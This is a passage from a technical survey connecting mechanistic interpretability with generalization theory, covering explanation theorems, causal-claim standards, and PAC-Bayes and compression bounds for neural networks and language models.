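The author lists of two papers also show that some people already work on both interpretability and generalization theory. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come from companies, non-profit organizations and universities. Simon and colleagues are fourteen researchers who mostly work at universities and research institutes. Only Eric Michaud is on both lists, but the interpretability paper's list also includes Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who work on singular learning theory. Two papers are far too few to measure a whole field.

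### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for how the fields should relate. They believe a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging. It would describe how training changes a network, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. It would predict coarse quantities, such as test performance or the curvature of the loss, instead of tracking every weight.

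They point to five kinds of progress:

- Theorists can solve some simplified models of learning exactly.
- Networks become easier to analyze in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Simple laws describe some large-scale measurements, including how test loss falls as models and data sets grow.
- Researchers can separate the effects of training settings such as the learning rate.
- Similar patterns appear in very different networks.

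The work on training settings has the clearest practical use. Under ordinary scaling rules, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. With a method called μP, the best rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can find a good rate on a small network and use it on a large one.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability to its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to its psychology. Biologists describe particular organs and organisms, which the laws of physics constrain but don't describe in detail. Similarly, learning mechanics could predict how a network's loss will fall without identifying the circuit that completes "ABABA". Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

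They think theorists could help interpretability researchers by testing four common assumptions:

- **Linear representability:** features correspond to directions in the network's internal activity.
- **Locality:** a feature or circuit occupies a limited part of the network.
- **Sparsity:** each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs.
- **Compositionality:** complex computations are built from simpler parts.

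A mathematical theory could show when these assumptions hold and when they fail. If a network spread some computation across all its parts, for example, a search for a small circuit would miss most of it. Theorists could also explain how mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues hope that training will play the role in interpretability that evolution plays in biology, where an organ's history helps explain its structure.

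In return, interpretability researchers can give theorists specific things to explain. Theorists have often assumed highly simplified data, and their predictions have not always matched what happens in practice. The discovery of induction heads led theorists to model how these heads develop. They have also tried to explain why networks trained on certain algebra problems represent numbers with waves of different frequencies.

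This proposal gives classical generalization bounds a minor role. Simon and colleagues accept the statistical view that networks favor simple functions, but they think only a close study of training will show how this preference arises. Their open problems include which measure of simplicity is right and whether circuits result from minimizing it. Even if learning mechanics succeeded, researchers could not use it to determine which algorithm a particular language model had learned. The analogy suggests a reasonable division of labor, but that division is still mostly a plan.

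Interpretability researchers also disagree about their goal. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory of networks and a pragmatic camp that wants targeted interventions for particular problems. An ambitious researcher might try to trace every step by which a model decides to refuse a request, while a pragmatic one might be content with an adjustment that stops the model from refusing harmless medical questions, as long as it works on a good test. Joshi and colleagues describe the pragmatic approach as improving models against measurable proxies instead of using their internals to explain behavior. Part of the field has thus returned to the kind of score that machine learning adopted in the 1990s. An adjustment that scores well on the proxy may still not work elsewhere.

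### Demands for stricter claims

Simon and colleagues count Sharkey and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues among a growing number of researchers who want firmer foundations for interpretability. Joshi and colleagues see two recurring faults, findings that fail on new cases and causal claims that go beyond their evidence. They separate three kinds of claim, using as an example a model that refuses harmful requests:

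- **Association:** activity in one layer predicts whether the model will refuse. This establishes only that the information is present there.
- **Intervention:** replacing that activity changes how often the model refuses. This establishes an effect under the tested conditions, but other parts of the network may also cause refusals, and the effect may disappear on new attempts to evade the model's safeguards.
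- **Counterfactual:** for one harmful request that the model answered, a specific internal change would have made it refuse. Extending this to other requests requires a model of the causal structure.

Researchers often make a stronger kind of claim than their evidence supports. For example, a layer's activity might predict whether a model refuses a request only because an earlier layer influences both. The same data would also fit the claim that the later layer causes the refusal, and a more accurate probe wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations. Identification means showing that the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out the alternatives.

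In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten selected papers for such assumptions. None of the papers had a section devoted to them, and their authors repeatedly treated good validation scores as support for causal claims. Two people who coded thirty papers found a similar pattern, though some counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

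The statisticians Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. Many findings rest on a few examples or on qualitative judgments, so researchers may choose favorable cases or fit an interpretation too closely to particular inputs. Maleki and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's behavior a circuit explains, with a measure like the R² of a regression. They also recommend correcting for the number of candidates when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

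Suppose a researcher measures how often a neuron's activity correctly predicts a refusal on 100 prompts. Under the formula for held-out tests, the margin at 95% confidence is about 12 percentage points for a neuron chosen in advance, but about 25 points for the best of 10,000 neurons, after correcting for the selection. An interpretation chosen for its success on a sample can overfit just as a classifier can, so interpretability researchers need some generalization theory to evaluate their findings.

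Others want guarantees that cover more than average behavior. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls on physicists and safety researchers to develop such guarantees using renormalization, a method from physics for finding which details of a system still matter at larger scales. It proposes new toy models and new feature-extraction tools that would keep these scales separate, but leaves building them to future work.

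## Theorems about explanations

Since 2019, a few papers have used learning theory to study explanations. They prove theorems about how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, whether a well-explained model generalizes better, and how much an explanation can reveal about a complex model. Nearly all of them treat an explanation as a function from a small class.

### Interpretability as a smaller class

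In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) leave interpretability undefined and assume that someone has judged each model in a hypothesis class H to be interpretable or not. They write H_I for the set of interpretable models. The judgment may depend on the task and the audience, but it must not depend on the training sample. For images, H_I might contain the networks whose saliency maps a group of annotators finds sensible. Enforcing interpretability then means choosing the model with the lowest training error from H_I instead of from H.

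The risk of the chosen model ĥ has two parts:

risk(ĥ) = R\*(H) + ( risk(ĥ) − R\*(H) )

R\*(H), the approximation error, is the lowest risk of any model in the class. The rest of the chosen model's risk is the estimation error, which comes from having to choose using a finite sample. Because H_I is part of H, its approximation error can't be lower, but its estimation error often is. Estimation error is at most twice the largest difference between risk and training error in the class, and that difference can't be larger in H_I than in H. The factor of two arises because training error may understate the chosen model's risk and overstate the best model's. The restriction improves accuracy if it reduces estimation error by more than it increases approximation error.

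Suppose H contains every function of ten yes-or-no features, and H_I contains only the 59,049 rules that require, forbid or ignore each feature. Suppose the best of these rules has a risk 5 percentage points above that of the best function in H. With 2,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the estimation error to 12 points for H_I and 84 points for H, so H_I has a much better guarantee. With a million examples, the limits are 0.5 and 3.8 points, and H has the better guarantee because the difference between them is less than the 5 points of added risk.

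The comparison changes if H contains a function that makes almost no errors. Estimation error can then shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n, and a restriction that excludes this function may slow learning even though it makes the class smaller. So the common belief that interpretability reduces accuracy and Rudin's evidence that it need not can both be right, for different problems and sample sizes.

A restriction can also increase computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three conditions joined by "or", where each condition lists features that must be present or absent. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn these rules if it has to state its answer in that form. But any such rule is equivalent to a list of requirements that must all be met, where each requirement names three features and is met if at least one of them is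 present or absent as specified. An efficient algorithm can learn such lists. With 20 features there are up to 64,000 possible requirements, so the list may be far too long to read. The list form can also express more rules, so it needs more data. By the counting formula from Valiant's setting, about 1,400 examples are enough for 5% error in the readable form, compared with nearly 900,000 in the list form.

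This framework doesn't cover explanations of single predictions or degrees of interpretability. Its theorems also hold for any subset of H, as Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge, so the mathematics doesn't depend on the subset being interpretable.

### When many models are accurate

Whether a restriction to H_I loses little accuracy depends on whether H_I contains an accurate model, which can't be determined from its size alone. In 2019 Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr formalized Rudin's argument that a readable model is probably among the many that fit about equally well. They studied the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. The name comes from a film where witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

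Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) summarize the result in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*. If a simple class of models approximates a complex class well, and many models in the complex class come close to the best training performance, then the simple class's complexity gives a tighter bound on how well models from the complex class generalize.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the set matters. Suppose a share r of the models in the complex class belongs to the Rashomon set, and the simple class consists of k models scattered through the complex class as if at random. The probability that none of the simple models is in the set is

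(1 − r)ᵏ

With 59,049 simple rules and a Rashomon set that contains one model in 10,000, the probability that none of the rules is in the set is about 0.3%, so an accurate simple rule almost certainly exists. If the set contains only one model in a million, that probability rises to 94%.

The assumption of random scattering is the weak point, because simple rules resemble one another and might all fall outside the Rashomon set. The set can also be a tiny fraction of a large class of functions. If all 1,024 combinations of ten binary features are equally likely and one function is right about every combination, fewer than one function in 10¹⁶⁰ is right about at least 90% of them. A simple accurate rule may still exist because the pattern in the data is simple, but the size of the Rashomon set gives no reason to expect one.

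If researchers find such a rule, they can use it in place of a network, but it doesn't explain the network. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong in 6% of cases can disagree in up to 12% of them.

### Bounding a model through its local explanations

The local explanations that Li and colleagues study are surrogates. For each input x, a simple function g_x, usually linear, approximates the trained model f near x. Much of the field uses explanations of this kind. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad, all fit local approximations and differ only in the neighborhood and error measure they use.

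Suppose f predicts house prices. The usual way to score an explanation is to take a real house x, alter it slightly, and check whether g_x matches f on the altered house. Li and colleagues reverse the roles. They take the explanation made for an altered house x′ and check it on the real one. The average error is the mirrored neighborhood fidelity, or MNF:

MNF = average of ( f(x) − g_x′(x) )²

Despite the name, a lower value means a more faithful explanation.

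The reversal matters because a model can behave erratically on inputs that never occur. In one of the paper's examples, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − βx₁x₂², and x₂ is zero in all real data, so f equals x₁ there. With β = 100, the best linear explanation near the origin has a slope in x₁ of −99 under the usual score and 1 under MNF.

Their main theorem concerns mean squared error. Leaving out a small term for the confidence level, it states that

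test error ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF on new data + 4 × MNF on training data + C

C = 16 B ρ R (ln n + 1)

Here the outputs lie between −B and B, n is the number of training examples, and R is essentially the Rademacher complexity of the class of local functions. The factor ρ measures how little the neighborhoods overlap, from 1 if they all coincide to √n if none overlap. In a simple case where each neighborhood covers 1% of the data, ρ is 10.

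The proof uses the explanations as an intermediate step between the model and the labels. The squared difference between f(x) and the label is at most twice the squared difference between f(x) and the explanation plus twice that between the explanation and the label. Averaging the first term over new data gives MNF. Uniform convergence over the class of explanations bounds the second using the explanations' error on the training sample. That error splits in the same way into the explanations' mismatch with f and f's training error. The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of f's class, so f can be a network of any size.

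Narrowing the neighborhoods makes the explanations more faithful but raises ρ. The bound is therefore small only if simple functions approximate f well over wide regions. Li and colleagues conclude that a more interpretable model has a better guarantee.

They tested parts of this on several regression data sets from the public UCI archive. They trained neural networks both in the ordinary way and with a method that penalizes poor local explanations, then fitted linear explanations with neighborhoods of different widths. At some widths, ρ grew only about as fast as n^0.2 while MNF stayed low. If R shrinks as 1/√n, then C falls roughly as n^(−0.3), ignoring the logarithm, so ten times as much data would cut C by about half.

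Li and colleagues did not compute the whole bound, and its constants are large. Suppose B is 1, R is 1/√n and ρ is 10. With 10,000 examples, C is about 16, but no squared error can exceed 4. Bringing C down to 4 would take about 300,000 examples. For images, they expect the neighborhoods to overlap so little that the bound is trivial. Calculating the bound also requires extra unlabeled data to measure MNF. Another version doesn't need this data, but it bounds the error of the explanations instead of the error of f.

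A related theorem covers overfitting by the explanations, which can happen when a method fits them all to the same finite sample. For a model fixed beforehand, the theorem bounds MNF on new data by MNF on that sample plus a term proportional to ρ. Li and colleagues tested this by fitting explanations to half of the original test data and evaluating them on the other half. The explanations fitted the first half better, and on most data sets the difference shrank as the neighborhoods widened. Wider neighborhoods always worsened the fit on the first half, but over some ranges they improved it on the second, because explanations for very narrow neighborhoods were fitted to too few data points.

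A person who asks about one house reads one linear function, but the bound depends on the functions for all possible houses. Nobody reads all of those, so even a tight version of the theorem would not give people a readable description of the model.

### One tree for the whole model

A single small decision tree would avoid this problem. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when such a tree can imitate a given classifier c, such as a neural network. The tree may use only yes-or-no questions from a simple class H, and its depth is the largest number of questions it asks about any input. They define two properties:

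- **Approximable:** for every distribution of inputs and every ε > 0, some finite tree disagrees with c on at most a share ε of inputs.
- **Interpretable:** a single function of ε limits the depth these trees need under every distribution, at least once ε is small enough.

One might expect a whole range of cases, in which the necessary depth grows slowly for some classifiers and quickly for others. Bressan and colleagues prove that if H has a finite VC dimension, there are only three. Either c is not approximable, or it is approximable but not interpretable, or there is a constant κ such that

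depth needed ≤ κ for every distribution and every ε > 0

Suppose c separates the points inside a circle from those outside. If H contains only questions about the horizontal coordinate, no tree can do this accurately. If the questions can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle, but it needs more and more lines as the data concentrate near the edge. If there is an empty ring around the circle, a polygon that fits inside the ring separates the points perfectly. Eight sides are enough if the ring's width is a tenth of the circle's radius, and 23 are enough if it is a hundredth.

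The proof starts from a much weaker condition, that under every distribution some tree of depth d does better than chance by a fixed margin γ. For any finite set of points, von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives a weighting of these trees whose vote is right on every point. Because H has a finite VC dimension, a fixed number r of the trees can reproduce that vote. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each new leaf, and so on, produces one tree of depth at most rd. Uniform convergence extends the result from the finite set to the whole distribution.

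If the weak condition fails, some sequence of distributions requires ever deeper trees, and no fixed depth is enough for a suitable mixture of them.

If the VC dimension of H is infinite, the guaranteed depth is

d / (2γ²) × log( 1 / (2ε) )

Bressan and colleagues don't know whether a constant is also enough here. Suppose that under every distribution, some tree of depth 3 agrees with c at least 60% of the time. The formula then guarantees 99% agreement only at a depth of several hundred. The constant κ can also be large, so "interpretable" in this theorem doesn't mean that a person could read the tree.

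The theorem shows that the trees exist, but it gives neither an efficient way to find them nor the number of examples needed. The right tree may also change with the distribution and with ε, though its depth stays within the limit. For example, a hospital might need a new tree to explain the same network if its mix of patients changed.

A shallow tree could still support a bound on the network's risk, which is at most the tree's risk plus the rate at which the two disagree. People can measure that rate on unlabeled data. For the tree's risk, they could use a VC bound, or the Occam bound if there are finitely many possible questions, provided they fixed the permitted depth before seeing the training data.

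### When an explanation adds information

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still add nothing, as when a bank tells an applicant "we refused the loan because our model's output was a refusal". *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines what an explanation adds by which functions it leaves possible.

Suppose the applicant knows only that the bank's model f belongs to some class F. The applicant sees the output f(x₀) and then an explanation of it. This gives two sets:

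F_predict = functions in F with the same output at x₀ as f

F_explain = functions in F_predict for which the same explanation is valid

The explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function. It is informative if it also lowers the Rademacher complexity:

Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

The remaining functions must be worse at matching random labels than the functions that were possible before. If F contains only linear functions, the output and gradient at x₀ together determine f completely, so the gradient is highly informative.

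The table gives the main results for four kinds of explanation. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 30,000 and at least two existing loans", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets the opposite decision.

| Explanation | Not informative if F contains | Informative if F contains |
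|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions with outputs from −1 to 1 | functions whose gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth, or all continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
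| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, or all continuous functions |

The negative results share one method of proof, which starts with any function in F_predict that matches random labels on n points. For gradients, one can change this function inside a tiny region around x₀ so that it has the required gradient there. With probability 1, a small enough region contains none of the n points, so the altered function matches the labels just as well.

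Although SHAP averages over large parts of the data, its values at x₀ depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A very deep tree can match the random labels inside boxes small enough to avoid all such inputs. If trees can be of any depth, the result holds even for sums of separate tree functions of each feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

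Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals, by contrast, guarantee the model's decision throughout a region. If the nearest refusal is at distance 5 from an approved application, the model approves every application closer than that. Günther and colleagues note that practical programs search for a nearby counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

The paper's title is a stronger claim than its theorems support. The theorems are about classes of functions, which represent what the recipient of an explanation knows, rather than the complexity of a single function. For example, the gradient of a perfectly linear model is uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable. Some explanations are also informative for very large classes, as the table shows.

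Günther and colleagues conclude that without a promise of simplicity or stability, nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations. This conclusion is too strong for counterfactual explanations. An applicant who learns that the bank would approve the same application with 5,000 more in income knows something true and can act on it. Rademacher complexity does not capture this information because the information concerns a single input. Günther and colleagues reply to such objections that practical methods also examine f at other inputs, so one should judge the methods by what they reveal about f. That standard is reasonable for an auditor but less so for the applicant.

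Their definition also counts any reduction in complexity, however small. Limits on how fast gradients change can range from very strict to very loose, and the theorem doesn't show at what point explanations become too weak to use. Other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a class simple enough for informative gradients may still be complex enough for practical work.

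A developer could make explanations more informative by disclosing such limits, or by guaranteeing that the explanation changes little within a stated distance of x₀. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations without these additions are suitable under the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But someone would have to check the developer's claims. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors or groups of users who pool decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent, and proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes.

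An informative explanation does not automatically give a tighter generalization bound, even though both use Rademacher complexity. F_explain depends on the trained model, and therefore on the training sample, but a standard bound requires a function class fixed before the sample is drawn.

### What the size of a class leaves out

All these theorems use the size or flexibility of a class of functions. Like code length, these measures do not depend on what the functions mean to people. If a fixed shuffle replaced each of the 1,024 possible records with another before the 59,049 rules were applied, the class would keep its size and its bounds, and a shallow tree that tested the shuffled features would still be shallow. But a rule that required "employed" and "no existing debt" would pick out records with nothing obvious in common.

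Dziugaite and colleagues let people decide which models count as interpretable and so belong to H_I. Bressan and colleagues extend their theorem from depth to many other measures of complexity, including one that gives every formula a complexity of zero. They say this choice would yield nothing interesting, but their conditions don't require a measure to track what people understand.

The explanations in these theorems also describe what a model outputs, not how it computes the output. Li and colleagues give an example in which a model f depends only on x₁, but another feature, x₃, always equals x₁ in the data. Explanations that use x₁, x₃ or −x₁ + 2x₃ then have the same MNF. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MNF is not meant to identify what a model causally depends on. If x₁ and x₃ differ in later data, only the explanation that uses x₁ alone will still predict the model's output.

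An explanation can match the model on every tested input and still miss the mechanism. For example, two networks might decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s in different ways. One counts the 1s and checks at the end whether the total is even, while the other stores a single bit and flips it at each 1. On short strings they compute the same function, so the same tree describes both. On a very long string, the total may exceed the largest number the first network can store, and that network may fail while the other still works. Dziugaite and colleagues' framework could distinguish them, because its H contains representations of functions and a panel could accept one network and reject the other. But if the networks compute the same function on the inputs in question, a VC bound is the same whichever one the panel accepts.

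## Complexity measured on the trained network: compression and singular learning theory

Since about 2017, theorists have made more progress on generalization by measuring the complexity of the trained network than by measuring that of the class it belongs to. Some measure how few bits can specify the network, and others measure how much its weights can vary before its loss rises.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

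David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. They apply to a model that draws its weights at random for each prediction. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution P over possible weights, called the prior. Training then produces another distribution Q, called the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

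average risk under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

Q may depend on the data in any way, but P must not depend on the data. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q concentrates on weights that had low probability under P. The term ln(n/δ) increases with the confidence required of the bound and is usually small.

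If Q puts all its probability on one function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). When the prior gives h a probability of 2^(−L), this equals L ln 2, the complexity term of the Occam bound for a code of L bits. If Q is instead the prior restricted to a region with prior probability 1/1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many functions the region contains. The divergence doesn't include the bits needed to specify one function within the region.

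### The first useful numbers

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied this idea to networks with many more weights than training examples. John Langford and Rich Caruana had done something similar around 2001 for networks with two hidden units, testing how far each weight could move without raising the training error. That method fails for large networks, where most individual weights have almost no effect.

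Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 MNIST digits to separate only two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. After training each network normally, they added random noise to its weights and adjusted both the weights and the amount of noise on each one to minimize the bound. The prior was a normal distribution centered on the network's random starting weights, which don't depend on the data.

For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 63 weights. The noisy network had a training error of 2.8%. The formula above gives a bound of about 24.5%, and a tighter version that Dziugaite and Roy used gives 16.1%. The bound for their largest network, with 2.4 million weights, was 22.3%. The networks' test error was about 3%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

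These were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks of this kind. They apply to the noisy network rather than the original one, and they don't show which property makes so much noise harmless.

### From noise to compression

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added noise to one layer of a trained image classifier and found that the noise faded quickly as it passed through later layers, while the signal from the image survived. A layer that resists noise also tolerates the errors that compression introduces.

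Their method fixes a set of random matrices before anyone sees the training data. Each layer's weight matrix is then replaced by a short list of numbers that record how closely it matches each random matrix. If q such numbers, each with r possible values, are enough to reproduce the network's outputs on the training set to within a margin γ, then

risk of the compressed network ≤ share of training examples the original gets right by less than γ, or gets wrong + a term of order √( q ln r / n )

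The compression method described one late layer of 2.36 million weights with about 22,700 numbers. For an earlier layer of 590,000 weights it needed 3.5 million numbers, more than the layer originally had. These counts leave out constants, logarithms and the effect of depth, so Arora and colleagues did not obtain a non-vacuous bound. Their measure kept improving after the training error had reached almost zero, and so did the test error.

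The theorem covers only the compressed network. In 2021, Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extended it to the original one.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression software that engineers had developed to fit networks onto phones. They started with LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 431,000 weights, set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero, and rounded the rest to one of 16 values. Recording the positions of the nonzero weights, the 16 values, and which value each weight took required 8.1 kibibytes (KiB). Because the network also tolerated some noise in its weights, they could subtract 1.9 KiB from this total, and the resulting bound on the error rate was 46%.

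On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a small network, to an effective size of 350 KiB. It classified 65% of the training images correctly, and the bound on its error was 96.5%. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories has an error rate of 99.9%, so the guarantee is only slightly better than chance. They estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to about 30 KiB.

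Zhou and colleagues also proved that an algorithm whose networks tend to overfit can't, on average, produce networks with short descriptions. An overfitted network treats its training examples differently from new ones, so its weights must contain information about which examples it saw. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, removing half of a network's weights barely reduced its training accuracy, even when the labels were random. As more weights were removed, training accuracy fell faster for networks trained with a larger share of random labels.

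### A short vector in a random subspace

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the description much shorter by changing how the network was trained. Instead of adjusting all D weights separately, they wrote the weight vector as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix (not the prior), and w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Training changes only w. Anyone who knows the random seed can reproduce θ₀ and P, so only w has to be described.

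Lotfi and colleagues rounded each entry of w to one of a few values, which were also learned during training, and gave shorter codewords to the more common values. Suppose w has 1,000 entries, each taking one of seven values and needing two bits on average. The entries then need 2,000 bits, the list of values and their frequencies needs 182, and the coding method needs 2, for a total of 2,184. On 60,000 examples, the Occam bound for codes of varying length adds about 11 percentage points to the training error.

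The best description of a digit classifier in their experiments took 0.38 kilobytes (KB), 94% less than the one Zhou and colleagues used. The best ImageNet description took 46.3 KB. The table compares bounds on the error rate.

| Task | Random guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% |
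| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

Lotfi and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 16.6% by training the prior on part of the data and calculating the bound on the rest. But they argue that this explains very little, because nearly all the learning then happens while the prior is trained, which the bound doesn't measure. The remaining data serve as an ordinary held-out test.

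The bounds with an untrained prior did depend on the structure of the data. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, compressed better than fully connected networks with the same number of weights. The convolutional networks lost this advantage when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, and every bound was 100% when they shuffled the labels. Their best bounds on CIFAR-10 were 74.7% with ordinary training, which uses small random batches, and 75.3% with training on all the data at once. Random batches therefore don't seem to be necessary for a network to compress well.

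The compressed object is therefore a short list of rounded numbers that nobody can interpret. Each entry of w shifts weights throughout the network by random amounts, so it doesn't correspond to a neuron, a feature or a step in a calculation. A different random seed would give a different list. To learn what the network computes, a researcher would have to multiply w by P, recover all D weights, and analyze those. The code is short because it omits what the data didn't determine, but the remaining bits are arranged to suit the compression method.

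Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. Their bounds apply to compressed networks and favor smaller networks even though larger ones usually generalize better.

### Language models

Once a network has been compressed, calculating a bound is easy. Wilson's recipe is to train the model, measure its training loss and the size of the stored file, and put both numbers into the formula. Language models need extra steps because their loss on a single token (a word or part of a word) has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on one another.

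Lotfi and others dealt with both problems in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023; conference version 2024). They treated whole documents as the independent examples and limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 10% guessing, for example, the loss on any token is at most 19 bits. They again compressed a rounded vector in a random subspace, which this time specified restricted changes to the model's weight matrices.

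Documents are much scarcer than tokens, so a second paper from 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, using a theorem for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. This allowed bounds for models with billions of weights. But the guarantee is narrower. It bounds the model's loss if each next token were redrawn after the same preceding text, and doesn't directly cover new documents.

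Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked why larger language models generalize better. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing usually train on about 20 tokens per weight. At four bits per weight, describing the model then takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever its size. Finzi and colleagues found that larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to a fixed number of bits, and that their loss varies less from token to token. Both effects tighten the bound as models grow, whereas the bounds Lotfi and colleagues had reported for images favored small models.

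### Does compression imply generalization?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure how many bits it takes to send the training labels to someone who already has the images and the same training program. They do not compress the weights.

The sender transmits the first block of labels without a model, at 3.3 bits per label if there are ten categories. The sender and receiver each train a network on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the network assigned a probability of 50% takes one bit, and a label with a probability near 100% takes almost none. They retrain and continue until all the labels have been sent. The receiver can then train the same final network without having received any weights.

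Yang and colleagues subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network to get the prequential regret. They prove that this regret is, on average, at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights in a code matched to the networks this training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires the final network to assign the training labels at least as much probability as someone who knew only the weights and images could. This condition can fail if the network fits badly or has memorized its labels, and it can't be checked directly for deep networks.

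The experiments used 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the regret and the generalization gap was 0.92, compared with 0.08 to 0.25 for an estimate of how much information the weights contained about the data. Three badly fitted networks on CIFAR-100 had a negative regret, which can't be a description length because description lengths are never negative.

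The high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the regret is close to a sum of generalization gaps measured at different stages of training. The network that encodes each block of labels has not yet trained on that block, so the regret is the sum of losses on fresh data minus the final training loss. One would expect this quantity to track the final gap even if compression played no role.

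Yang and colleagues also derive a generalization bound, but as stated it is always vacuous. It applies to a fixed set of labeled examples split at random into training and test examples, and the code has to identify the split as well as the weights. As a result, the bound can exclude only outcomes less likely than δ/2 divided by the number of possible splits. With two training and two test examples, there are six splits, so the cutoff is δ/12. If a network mislabels two of the four examples, both errors fall in the test half with probability 1/6, which is well above the cutoff, so the bound can't exclude a test error of 100%. The same calculation shows that the bound is vacuous for every sample size, so the paper's evidence that compression implies generalization comes from the correlations.

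### When the good weights don't form a bowl

Many of these bounds depend on how much noise a network tolerates, and many proofs assume that this amount is the same for every weight. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, allow more noise on weights that matter less, and obtain bounds comparable to or tighter than earlier ones based on the size of the weights. But they still use normal distributions, which suit a loss that rises like a bowl around the trained weights, while the low-loss region in neural networks often has a more complicated shape.

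Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing in the late 1990s, describes these shapes. A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different functions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the best weights. Neural networks are usually singular, meaning not regular. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output.

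The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, on a task where the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero along two crossing lines. A regular model with two weights might have the loss w₁² + w₂², which is zero at only one point.

Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1. In the regular model, the weights with a loss below 0.0001 fill a circle that covers 0.008% of the square of possible weights. In the singular model, they fill a narrow cross that covers 5.6%. Lowering this loss limit by a factor of 100 shrinks the circle's area by a factor of 100, but the cross's area by a factor of only about seven. For the cross, that factor approaches ten when the starting limit is much smaller.

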